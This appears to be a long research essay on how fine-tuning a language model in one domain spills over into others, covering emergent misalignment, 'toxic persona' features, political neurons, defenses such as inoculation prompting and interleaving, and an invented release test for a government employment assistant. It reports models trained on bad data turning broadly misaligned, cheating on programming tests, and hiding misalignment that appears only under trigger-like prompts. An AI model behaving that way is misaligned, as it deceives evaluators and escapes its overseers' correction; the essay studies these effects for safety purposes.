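The toy model assumes that the general change is more efficient, and the persona account offers a reason. A model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of people, because identifying the speaker helps predict what comes next. A person who gives dangerous advice about brakes is also likely to say other harmful things. Training on bad car advice strengthens whatever makes such advice more probable, including a persona of that kind, and this makes the persona's other habits more likely to appear too.

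Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation down into a few active features out of 2.1 million, each with its own direction. They picked the 1,000 features that had risen most in models trained on bad advice, then added each feature's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o.

The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment activates on speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misalignment. In the researchers' tests, the change in its activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. Its activation also rose noticeably when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, while the models'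 answers still looked fine. An operator with access to a model's activations might therefore get an earlier warning from this feature than from a questionnaire.

Misaligned reasoning models sometimes name such a persona in their written reasoning. One version of o3-mini, which OpenAI had rewarded for writing insecure code, referred to a "bad boy persona". Several of the strongest features concern sarcasm and satire, however, so a single evil character does not account for all the results. Adding a sarcasm feature made GPT-4o less accurate, while adding the toxic persona feature made it recommend more crimes without reducing its accuracy.

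Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models. Adding one feature to Gemma 3 27B made 62 percent of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Adding random features had almost no effect. However, only a fifth of the features the researchers had picked as likely causes did cause misalignment, and the features that changed most in fine-tuning were not the most effective at causing it. Some features that caused misalignment in a normal model also failed to cure it in a fine-tuned one. A feature that causes misalignment when added may therefore not be the cause in a given fine-tuned model.

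OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning that misaligns a model also makes some helpful-assistant features less active, and that reactivating them can realign the model. Many of these features do little to misalign a normal model when suppressed. So a misaligned model may have both gained a worse identity and lost some of its identity as an assistant.

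Persona vectors are a simpler version of the same idea. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) summarizes work by Runjin Chen and colleagues, who gave a model an evil system prompt and then a kind one, and used the difference between its activations under the two prompts as a direction. Fine-tuning on narrow data moved models along such directions. This method needs no autoencoder, and an operator could apply it to any trait they can describe in a prompt.

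### Where the personas come from

If personas come from pretraining, different pretraining text should produce different spillover. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activates the harmful features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably misalign the models, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did.

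Either the question-and-answer form or the machine-written phrasing could explain that difference. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues report a result that suggests it is the form. They trained models on chemistry answers that people had posted on a question-and-answer site. Both the most downvoted and the most upvoted answers caused broad misalignment, though the upvoted ones caused less. An assistant probably treats an answer as something it would say itself, and a story as something to describe. The employment service's 200 examples are all answers, the form whose effects seem to spread most.

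*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the amount of text about AI in models' pretraining data. One model's data left out some of this text, and another's included extra examples of well-aligned AI. After fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four models in the study became misaligned, including those that had behaved better beforehand. Stories about rogue AI are therefore not necessary for this effect. This is compatible with the persona account, because the pretraining data still includes human villains and careless advisers.

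A sharper test would use a model whose training data never covered the subject of the harmful data. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. That text contains nothing about hackers or software security, but models of this kind can write some simple Python programs after seeing a few examples. If insecure code misaligns a model by evoking the sort of person who would write it, Talkie should learn to write the code without becoming misaligned. Fine-tuning it on quack remedies or crooked investment tips in the style of the 1920s should misalign it, since its training text describes people who sold both. If insecure code misaligned Talkie equally, that would be evidence against an explanation based on learned associations.

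### Removing and adding a persona

Adding or subtracting features in a finished model reveals little about how training produces the change. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) intervened during training. The experiments used Qwen2.5-14B and a small group of directions, called a subspace, that Nadaf extracted before any fine-tuning.

Nadaf had the model write answers on four subjects, including code and sports. Nadaf then ran each answer through the model twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as careful. Because the answer's words were identical both times, the difference in activations reflects how the model represented the speaker. For each subject, Nadaf summarized this difference with four directions, which together span a subspace. The subspaces for different subjects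 overlapped by 51 percent on average, compared with less than 0.1 percent for random ones.

Fine-tuning on harmful advice normally made 27.7 percent of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the shared subspace from the activations throughout training, the rate was 0.0 percent. Removing a random subspace of the same size instead gave a rate of 27.5 percent. Nadaf also added the shared subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, and the rate rose from 0 to 45.4 percent as the strength increased, while adding a random direction had no such effect.

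Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the harmful advice. Its score for giving such advice on the training subject fell from 0.902 to 0, so there was no harmful behavior to spread to other subjects. The experiment therefore shows that the subspace is needed for this kind of harmful behavior, but not that it carries the behavior from one subject to another. An operator could not use the method as it stands, because it would also cancel the intended change.

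Removing the subspace after the model had become misaligned eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so other routes may exist by then. Preventing the weights from changing along the same directions during training made no difference (26.6 percent, against 26.7). These results all come from one model. Nadaf also took the subspace from a post-trained model, so it is unclear whether pretraining or post-training created it.

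Nadaf contrasts two explanations of why training in one domain changes behavior in others. On the *inference* account, training examples act as evidence about what sort of speaker would produce them, and the model's updated representation of that speaker affects its behavior in every domain. On the *accumulation* account, training changes whatever weights help with the task, and some of those weights happen to affect other behavior.

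Comparing ordinary insecure code with insecure code requested for teaching should separate these explanations, since the code is the same and only the implied intent differs. The first training step on ordinary insecure code pushed the model only about 7 percent further toward misaligned answers than a step on the teaching version. A step on harmless chat data pushed it further than either. After full training, 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the model's answers were misaligned when it was trained on ordinary insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 percent when it was trained on the teaching version. Betley and colleagues had found the reverse in GPT-4o. The evidence from this model that training works by inference about intent is therefore weak.

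### Overlapping features

A model needs to represent far more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. Suppose the directions for "bad advice" and "cruelty" each have length 1 and a dot product of 0.3. Training that adds 2 units along the "bad advice" direction then also adds 0.6 units along the "cruelty" direction, even if no training example was cruel.

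Minegishi and colleagues (2026) explain emergent misalignment by this kind of overlap. Vetter and colleagues report that Minegishi's team found data more likely to cause misalignment when its features lie close to toxic ones. This explanation doesn't involve a character or any inference about a speaker. If it is right, the harm a dataset does depends on measurable distances between features, so a developer could filter out the riskiest examples before training. Training on one subject could also affect an unrelated one if their features happen to lie close together.

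The two accounts can both be true. Features that often occur together in text may end up close together, and a persona would then be a cluster of overlapping features. The accounts differ most over features that overlap by accident, with no persona connecting them.

### Similarity to the training data

Li and colleagues argue that the spread of changes needs less explanation than accounts based on personas suggest. They argue that fine-tuning changes a model's answers most on prompts that resemble the training prompts, as in any other kind of machine learning.

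Li and colleagues fine-tuned six models on up to four harmful datasets each, for 12 combinations of model and dataset, and tested them on 822 real user prompts that a model could answer harmfully. For each prompt, they measured how far its activations in the starting model were from the average for the training prompts. The fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to that average, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The starting models showed almost no such pattern. The reported correlations come from the best layer for each model, which makes the relationship look somewhat stronger, but the pattern appeared in many layers.

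The link between a prompt's distance from the training data and harmful answers may partly reflect how open the questions are. With the three advice datasets, the prompts closest to the training data also tended to leave the model more freedom in how to answer. This was not the case with insecure code, yet distance still predicted harm.

The form of the data mattered as much as its subject. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. This cut misalignment by about half on average. The employment service's examples are ordinary questions and answers, much like what its users will type, so on this account their effects should spread further than if the same policy were written as, say, a form or a program.

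Li and colleagues also tested the claim that different datasets lead to one general direction. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. The directions from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3 percent. The general solution that Soligo and colleagues describe may be general only among datasets of a similar form. This does not directly contradict Nadaf, whose subspace did include code but came from descriptions of speakers, not from fine-tuned models. Rao and colleagues likewise see only limited evidence so far for a stable internal signature of emergent misalignment.

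Li and colleagues also tested the persona explanation by telling four models to be evil in a system prompt. Distance from the training data then no longer predicted harm in any consistent way, and they conclude that fine-tuning does not simply switch a model to an evil persona. This is a fair objection to the simplest version of the idea, but it does not rule out a persona that becomes active to different degrees depending on the prompt, which is closer to what Wang and colleagues propose.

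Adding a random token to a question, or rephrasing it, can change how harmful the answer is. Distance should also predict these changes, but it hardly does.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different approach. Fine-tuning moved the model's activations for training and test prompts in similar directions, and the movement was more similar for test prompts that had overlapped more with the training prompts beforehand. On the two larger test sets, a misaligned model's score on a question had an average correlation of 0.3 with the pretrained model's score on the same question. Activations from before fine-tuning explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation in scores afterwards. Earlier associations thus influence which answers go wrong, but the training data also has a large influence, since harmful datasets do not all spoil the same answers.

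### General political neurons

These accounts make different predictions for an operator who trains a lawful policy:

| Account | Answers that should change most for the employment service |
|---|---|
| General solution | Any subject where one broad lesson, such as a political leaning, also fits the 200 answers |
| Persona | Subjects on which people who would write such answers tend to agree |
| Overlapping features | Subjects whose features lie close to those of the policy, related or not |
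| Similarity to training data | Questions that resemble the 200 questions in form and subject |
| Earlier associations | Questions on which the pretrained model already tended that way |

None of these explanations fits the behavioral experiments perfectly. Graham and colleagues found that training on right-leaning economics answers shifted models' answers on criminal justice more than on any other category. This fits a persona or a general political lesson better than similarity, though nobody measured how far apart those prompts were inside the model. But models trained on conservative or liberal conversations shifted less on more distant questions, as similarity predicts. Terry's models, trained on sports teams, took on no recognizable politics, which a simple persona explanation would not predict.

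The general-solution account helps explain why mixing in ordinary questions reduced the spillover in Graham and colleagues' economics experiments. Training on ordinary answers acts somewhat like a KL penalty, because the loss rises if the model's answers on other subjects change.

The most direct internal evidence on political spillover comes from Zhang, Yang and colleagues, who studied individual neurons, the single units that make up a model's layers. For each of six topics, they trained one version of each of four small models on left-leaning answers and another on right-leaning answers, then ran the same text through both versions. They classed neurons as political if their activations (one number per neuron) differed most between the two versions. Neurons that passed the threshold for all six topics were *general* political neurons, and the other political neurons were *topic-specific*.

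About 4.35 percent of the neurons were general and only 0.65 percent were topic-specific, so training on immigration and training on science changed largely the same neurons. This is consistent with a model learning a political leaning rather than a position on one topic. But some neurons may vary a lot after any fine-tuning, and a comparison with models trained on opposite answers to nonpolitical questions would have helped to rule that out.

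To test for causation, the researchers copied neuron activations from a right-leaning model into the starting model as it wrote its answers. Copying the general neurons' activations moved its answers to the right on all topics, while copying those of the topic-specific neurons mainly moved its answers on that topic.

They then froze the weights of the general neurons during right-leaning training. In Llama 3.1 8B, the typical shift on other topics fell from 0.63 to 0.42, on a scale where −1 is fully left and +1 fully right, and the trained topic still moved as intended. Freezing randomly chosen neurons did not help. The researchers report an average reduction of 20 percent, but for this model that figure appears to be the absolute drop of 0.21, which is about a third of the original shift. The reduction also depended heavily on the training topic. Freezing halved the spillover from training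 on crime but barely changed it for science.

The general neurons carry part of the political spillover, but about two thirds of it remains when their weights are frozen. Training may change other neurons that serve the same purpose. Similarly, removing Nadaf's subspace from a finished model left most of the misalignment in place. Freezing more neurons did not eliminate the spillover, which rose again when the researchers froze 25 percent of them.

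Political spillover resembles emergent misalignment in that training on one subject changes something the model also uses for others, and researchers can reproduce part of the effect by changing it directly. For politics, however, nobody in these studies compared the loss of a general and a narrow solution, or removed a persona during training. The narrow solution is also harder to define for politics, because a view on pay scales and a view on pensions may share a reason, while risky investment advice and contempt for people are plainly separate. A model that applies the same reason to both political views has generalized correctly by one standard and overstepped the operator's authority by another, and measuring its neurons cannot settle which standard is right.

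## Experiments in keeping a change within its subject

An operator can limit the spread of a change without knowing exactly why it spreads. A vendor can alter the fine-tuning, repair the model afterwards, or train it beforehand to resist broad changes. An operator can also leave the weights alone and set values while the model is answering. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on emergent misalignment, because it is easy to produce and measure. The results are therefore only a rough guide to confining a lawful policy.

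A useful method must also leave the intended change in place. Removing a persona during training prevented all the spillover in Nadaf's experiment, but it also stopped the model from learning the training subject.

### Five methods compared

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five methods that a company could build into a fine-tuning service. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, with 5,400 examples of each. Harmful answers on the training subject represent the change a customer wants, and misaligned answers to general questions are the spillover.

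- A *KL penalty* keeps the model's probabilities close to the starting model's, here on the training examples themselves instead of Soligo and colleagues' outside prompts.
- *LDIFS* penalizes changes in the model's activations instead of its probabilities.
- *Preventive steering* adds an "evil" persona vector to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. With the vector already pushing the model toward evil answers, training has less reason to move the weights that way.
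- *Inoculation prompting* works similarly, but with a system prompt that tells the model to be evil during training.
- *Interleaving* mixes in ordinary questions with good answers, in this case 5 percent as many as the harmful examples.

Kaczér and colleagues also looked for the most useful ordinary examples to mix in. They scored each one by comparing its loss under aligned and misaligned models:

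score = (average loss under misaligned models − loss under aligned model) ÷ loss under aligned model

The full formula adds a small constant to the divisor so that very low losses don't distort the ranking. Suppose an answer has a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.6 under the misaligned ones. Its score is 0.6, while an answer with losses of 1.0 and 1.1 scores 0.1. Training on the first answer does more to reduce misalignment, because a misaligned model is less likely to give it. Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, and training on them made the model less coherent on general questions, so the researchers filtered them out.

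The table shows percentages of answers, averaged over the four harmful datasets. Each result comes from a single training run.

| Method | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Harmful, training subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Fine-tuning without a defense | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
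| Preventive steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |
| Interleaving, answers by the starting model | 1.9 | 14.5 | 36.6 |

Interleaving selected examples removed about 95 percent of the spillover and left the intended change intact. Preventive steering removed slightly more but weakened the intended change by about a third. The KL penalty kept the model most coherent but nearly halved the intended change, unsurprisingly, since a penalty calculated on the training examples directly opposes what the model learns from them. Calculating it on prompts outside the training set avoids that conflict, but the protection may not last. Kaczér and colleagues note that Soligo's team saw misalignment spread again after a little further training without the penalty.

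The methods also differed in their effects on harmless training. On algebra problems in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings, the model scored 30 to 38 percent after ordinary fine-tuning but only 0 or 1 percent with the KL penalty. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, reading questions in Faroese. Preventive steering did no damage in supervised fine-tuning, but it stopped reinforcement learning from improving accuracy on school math. Accuracy normally rose from 66 to 91 percent, but with the evil vector it stayed at 66 or fell to 38, depending on the vector's strength. A vendor therefore could not safely apply either method to every customer's job.

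The employment service could most easily use the method in the last row of the table, which is to put ordinary questions to the starting model and add the answers to the training data. But five percent of 200 examples is only ten, and in Graham and colleagues' experiments even one ordinary question per economics question removed only half of the leftward drift. Selecting examples by score might work better, but it would require models that had already drifted politically, and Kaczér and colleagues tested it only against harmful data.

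### Naming the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting did poorly in that comparison, but other teams have had more success with it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) illustrates the method with training answers that are all in Spanish and in capital letters. An operator who wants the capitals but not the Spanish adds "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and removes the instruction after training. The resulting model answers in English, in capitals.

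The likely explanation is that training changes a model most where it gives the training answers a low probability. If the model gives a Spanish reply a probability of 5 percent, the loss is −log(0.05), or about 3.0. If the instruction raises that probability to 95 percent, the loss is only about 0.05, so training does little to make the model more likely to reply in Spanish. The model still gives the capitals a low probability, so it learns them.

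*Inoculation Prompting* reports that training with a single instruction to be malicious almost eliminated emergent misalignment from three harmful datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behavior. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) report similar success in four settings. In one, they trained a model on code that cheats its tests while telling it to cheat. The model learned less of the cheating and lost little of the skill they wanted. Kaczér and colleagues got less consistent results. In the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, inoculation prompting prevented spillover well but also prevented much of the intended change.

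Inoculation prompting requires the operator to know which behavior to name in the prompt. According to *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, simple prompts failed against the deeper misalignment that comes from training on realistic examples of cheating. The only prompt that worked borrowed heavily from the one used to generate the data. Inoculation can also suppress traits the operator wants. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports that varying the prompt's wording sometimes restores these traits, but often makes the protection much weaker.

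An inoculated model may have learned the bad behavior and tied it to the prompt. *Conditional misalignment* describes a version of GPT-4.1 trained on obviously wrong answers, with a system prompt that asked for them. On the standard questions, the model gave no misaligned answers without a system prompt, but 10.4 percent of its answers were misaligned when it was given the training prompt. Even with a harmless prompt that asked for "obvious answers", 2.4 percent were misaligned, apparently because that prompt resembled the training prompt.

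Some changes to the training data reduce this problem. Including written reasoning in the examples cut the rate under the training prompt from 18.4 to 3.1 percent in DeepSeek-V3.1. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of answers from elsewhere cut the rate from 21.6 to 11.6 percent. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic got better results with inoculation, which reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in reinforcement learning on production environments. This may be partly because the model in that training reasons in writing and learns from its own answers.

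The employment service would want the model to learn the pay policy without a general political lean. During training, the service could tell the model that it leans left on every subject. But each of the 200 answers expresses both the policy and the lean, so the instruction might make the policy unsurprising too, and the model would then learn less of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* points out that filtering has the same limitation, since deleting an example that contains both a wanted and an unwanted trait removes both.

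### Mixtures that hide or strengthen a change

Mixing good data into the training set can still leave a model misaligned in particular contexts. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment*, 20 percent of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this mixture gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. One of these questions comes from a user who is bored on a road trip. When the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of the answers were misaligned.

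The gap was larger when they mixed insecure code with ordinary chat. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, even when 90 percent of its training data was insecure code. When a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, the rate was 25.0 percent, and it was still 22.3 percent when only 20 percent of the training data was insecure code. Kaczér and colleagues tested for spillover with the same eight standard questions, each in three formats, so interleaving may have worked less well than their figures suggest.

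Diluting bad training data with clean examples can even worsen misalignment that appears only under certain prompts. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of a model gaming the criteria for a task, all with a system prompt that told it to care only about passing the grading script. Under that prompt, 6.7 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3 percent for the starting model. When the researchers replaced four fifths of the bad examples with clean answers to similar tasks, given under a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7 percent under the grading-script prompt but was only 4.5 percent under the normal one.

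Clarke and colleagues suggest that contrast explains the result. If every example has the same kind of task and the same unusual prompt, the model cannot learn which one goes with the bad behavior. Clean examples show the task without the behavior, so training links the behavior to the prompt. Clean data less similar to the bad examples had a weaker effect. Replacing the original clean examples with Alpaca's general instructions gave a rate of 9.7 percent, and replacing them with school math problems gave 6.0 percent, no higher than the rate with the bad examples alone.

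The models were small, the researchers constructed the training data, and the rates are the highest that each run reached under the training prompt. Even so, an operator cannot assume that adding good data makes a dataset safer, or that a dataset that was harmless by itself will be harmless in a mixture. The operator has to test the model trained on the final mixture, using prompts that resemble each part of the data.

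### Repair after training

An operator that discovers misalignment after fine-tuning can train the model again on good examples. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to realign a misaligned model.

It is less clear how thorough this repair is. Most of the rapid recovery that Rao and colleagues saw disappeared when the good and bad answers had the same length. *Conditional misalignment* tested a much longer repair by training a model first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model then gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as before on a test of truthfulness, but it still gave misaligned answers when the system prompt resembled the coding data.

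MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found the same pattern. Safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of the misalignment remained when the model worked as an agent. Corrective training seems to work best in the situations its data covers.

None of these tests measured how repair affects a change the operator wants to keep. Repair might weaken the employment service's pay policy along with any spillover, judging by Seawell and colleagues' experiment on compassion for animals. Restoring the starting model and retraining it on better data is slower, but it leaves none of the earlier damage in the weights.

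### Training a model to resist before handover

A developer could also make the starting model less susceptible before operators receive it. OpenAI tested this idea in June 2026. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic conversations that call for fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about risk and openness to correction. The conversations cover twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering. In one, a manager wants to update hundreds of warehouse robots before important guests visit, and a good answer limits the risk without simply refusing.

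These conversations made up 5 percent of the data in a round of reinforcement learning, and the rest was standard data. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the trained model with one that had the same amount of training on standard data alone. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests from outside the training data, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant.

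In another version, the special 5 percent consisted only of health conversations. That model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. These gains count as spillover, though they are welcome. The gains depended on the reward. When the researchers used the multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of the tests they chose for this check.

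They then fine-tuned the trait-trained model on bad medical advice and compared it with a version from before any reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each score fell. The first two tests measure medical answers, and the others measure behavior outside medicine.

| Test | Without reinforcement learning | With trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
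| Misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | −0.27 | −0.16 |

The trait-trained model still learned most of the bad medical advice, but much less of the damage spread to other subjects. This is close to what an operator needs, since the model changed on the subject of the training and stayed largely the same elsewhere. However, the comparison doesn't show that the beneficial traits caused the resistance, because the trait-trained model had also been through a large amount of standard reinforcement learning and the other model had not. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning in general may make a model's behavior harder to change.

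The researchers tested whether the trait-trained model would also resist a legitimate local change, but only by prompting it. The model still followed a helpful prompt, and it resisted a harmful one more than the model with standard training did. A prompt for careful medical advice raised both models' average scores on five health tests by about 0.09. A prompt for bad medical advice lowered the trait-trained model's score by 0.12 and the other's by 0.25.

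The fine-tuning results are mildly encouraging too. If the model could still learn bad medicine, which conflicts with its training, it could probably learn a pay policy that doesn't conflict with it. Trouble is more likely when a lawful policy conflicts with one of the fifteen traits. For example, one trait is fairness by standards that apply to everyone, so if a country reserves some public jobs for veterans or members of a disadvantaged group, the model may follow that rule less readily or add objections to its answers. A trait about resisting hierarchy could also conflict with local expectations about seniority. Jagadeesh and colleagues say their traits are not meant to settle which values AI should have, but a model that keeps those traits would still limit what later operators could change.

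A direct test would be to take the trait-trained model and the model with equal standard training, fine-tune both on the same lawful policy, and compare how much each changed inside and outside the target domain. The researchers did not run this test.

Operators might also get better results if the model first learned the reasons for a rule. Example answers often leave the intended lesson unclear, as the employment service's 200 answers do, so Anthropic proposes an extra training stage, called model spec midtraining, to shape how a model generalizes from later fine-tuning.

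### Setting values without training

An operator can also set a model's values without changing its weights, either by prompting or by activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations as it generates text. Steering requires access to those activations, so an operator using a closed model usually has to rely on prompts.

Prompts can influence a model's responses across much of the target domain, as they did in Graham and colleagues' economics experiments. But a system prompt has to keep working throughout a long conversation, even if the user pushes the model in the opposite direction.

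Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model vs. User*, using ten-turn conversations with three open models as assistants and a fourth model as the user. Each conversation involved a choice between self-direction and security or between universalism and power, which are opposing values in Schwartz's theory. The researchers steered the assistant toward one value and had the user argue for the same value or its opposite. They compared a fixed system prompt, a prompt with reminders when the assistant drifted, a fixed steering direction, and a steering direction whose strength adapted to the assistant's activations.

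All three models initially favored self-direction over security and universalism over power. When the assistant and user pushed toward opposite values, the value the assistant initially favored usually prevailed. Effects that seemed successful in the first turns often faded or reversed. For example, when both the system prompt and the user pushed Llama-3.1-70B toward power, the model still moved back toward universalism by 0.94 standard units over the ten turns. With a fixed steering direction, it moved 0.44 units further toward power.

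Activation steering thus lasted longer than prompting, but in some directions it made the answers less coherent. The measurements come from an only moderately accurate probe of the model's activations, so they don't show how different the answers would seem to a person. Liscio and colleagues did not test a fine-tuned model, so it is unknown whether the effects of fine-tuning would last longer over a long conversation. The results give the employment service a reason to test a prompt over whole conversations, including some in which an employer argues against published pay scales.

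Spillover from these methods is easier to undo than spillover from fine-tuning, but it can still occur while they are in use, as it did with Graham and colleagues' left-leaning prompts. A steering direction affects every answer unless the operator restricts it. Liscio and colleagues tracked only the two opposing values in each conversation, so they could not detect changes on other subjects.

An operator can restrict either method by using it only for questions on the intended subject. The employment service could have a small classifier send questions about hiring and pay to a version with the policy prompt, and everything else to the unmodified model. This would also work with a LoRA version, since the service can switch the added matrices off. A question about vaccines would then normally reach the unmodified model, though the classifier would make mistakes, and some questions mix subjects,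 such as one about hiring a person with a criminal record.

### A release test for the employment assistant

The employment service needs to compare the assistant before and after the change, whichever method it uses. Suppose it fine-tunes a policy model on the 200 answers. It tests this model alongside the starting model, a matched control trained on neutral answers, and a few-shot preview with five of the 200 answers in the prompt. The service chooses its questions and sets its limits before training, so nobody can adjust them to fit the results. The figures below are invented.

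| Test | Limit | Starting model | Few-shot preview | Matched control | Policy model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the policy on new hiring and pay questions | at least 85% | 30% | 74% | 32% | 94% |
| Pensions and strikes (0 = right, 1 = left) | change of 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Prison sentences (0 = harsh, 1 = lenient) | change of 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Hobbies (0 = dislikes, 1 = likes) | change of 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
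| Refuses harmful requests | at least 95% | 98% | 98% | 89% | 88% |

The policy model easily passes the first test, which may be the only one a busy operator runs, but it fails three of the other four. Its stable answers about hobbies suggest that training has not disturbed the model generally, so the changes in its answers about pensions and prison sentences look like political drift.

The matched control helps the service choose a remedy. Refusals fell by 9 points in the control and 10 in the policy model, so almost all of the drop came from fine-tuning on employment questions in general. Rewriting the policy answers would not restore the refusals, but adding some examples of refusals to the training data might. More than half of the shift on prison sentences comes from the policy stance. To reduce that shift, the service could mix in the starting model's own answers about sentencing, train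 again and test with new questions.

The few-shot preview did not predict the problem with prison sentences, just as prompting did not predict the shift on criminal justice in Graham and colleagues' right-leaning experiment. But with the prompt, the assistant followed the policy 74 percent of the time, with no failures elsewhere. The service might do better to improve the prompt than to repair the fine-tuned model.

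Combining the results into one score could hide the failures. Suppose the test has 900 questions about hiring and pay and 100 about everything else, and the model answers 94 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second acceptably. The combined score is 90.6 percent, which looks like a pass. The service should set a separate limit for each subject. It should also train the policy model several times with different random seeds, and the test should include long conversations, upset users and questions written in the official style of the training data.

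A model that passes every test could still fail later. If it gives no harmful answers to 300 test questions, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 1 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level, or up to 1,000 harmful answers over 100,000 conversations. A larger test would lower this limit but could not bring it to zero.

The calculation also assumes that users ask the same kinds of questions as the testers. The model trained on poisonous fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and a thousand more questions about road trips might not have revealed the problem. An operator that knows its training data can guess some of the contexts that might matter, but it can't list every possible prompt. After release, the employment service should continue adding real users' questions to the test and keep the starting model available in case one of them reveals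 a problem.

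## What follows for letting operators and states set values

The employment service can use a release test to measure how far its assistant's answers about prison sentences have drifted, but not to establish whether it has the right to release the assistant. Subsidiarity supports local control over answers about hiring and pay, but the same principle can count against release if the fine-tuning also changes answers about sentencing, which is outside the service's remit.

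### The argument against local fine-tuning

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A body may set a model's answers only on questions it has the authority to decide.
2. Fine-tuning on those questions also changes the model's answers on other questions.
3. The body can neither foresee those changes nor confine them.
4. Therefore, a body that fine-tunes a model exceeds its authority.

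The premise about authority fits a public agency best. A law gives the employment service its task, which does not include sentencing policy. A private company, such as a retailer, may publish opinions on almost any subject, so if its shopping assistant drifts to the left, the company may lose customers but has not exceeded a mandate. A national parliament can legislate on both pay and sentencing. If it ordered the fine-tuning, the objection would be that it voted only on pay, but the fine-tuning also changed the model's answers on sentencing.

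Even a parliament has limited authority over an assistant's values. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) sorts values into universal ethics, the values of a nation, culture or industry, and the values of an organization or task. A state has a good claim to set national values and a company to set its own, but neither can claim authority over universal ethics. If training an assistant on a national policy also made it deceptive, the state's authority over the policy would not justify the deception.

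It is also unclear where a subject ends. The service might argue that pensions are deferred pay and so belong to its field. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which discusses handing government tasks to highly capable AI, warns that fuzzy boundaries between domains let an authority expand in the name of coordination. An operator can guard against this by writing down the target domain before training, so that it cannot later claim a spillover was planned.

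Fine-tuning a model's values in one domain often changes its answers in others, but the size of the change varies. Training on Graham and colleagues' economics data changed answers on many other subjects, while Nie and colleagues kept the drift small by also training on the values they wanted to preserve. None of these experiments trained a model on a real government policy and compared it with a matched control, so the service cannot use them to estimate how much its own fine-tuning would change other answers.

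Some of the changes may be welcome. In OpenAI's experiment, training a model on good health conversations made it cheat less on programming tasks. But a good result does not give an organization authority it lacked. If the employment service's training improved the assistant's answers on vaccines, the health ministry would still have reason to ask who had approved the change. Pointing to benefits also works only where people agree on what counts as better. Nearly everyone wants less cheating, but no neutral measure can show that lenient answers on prison sentences are an improvement.

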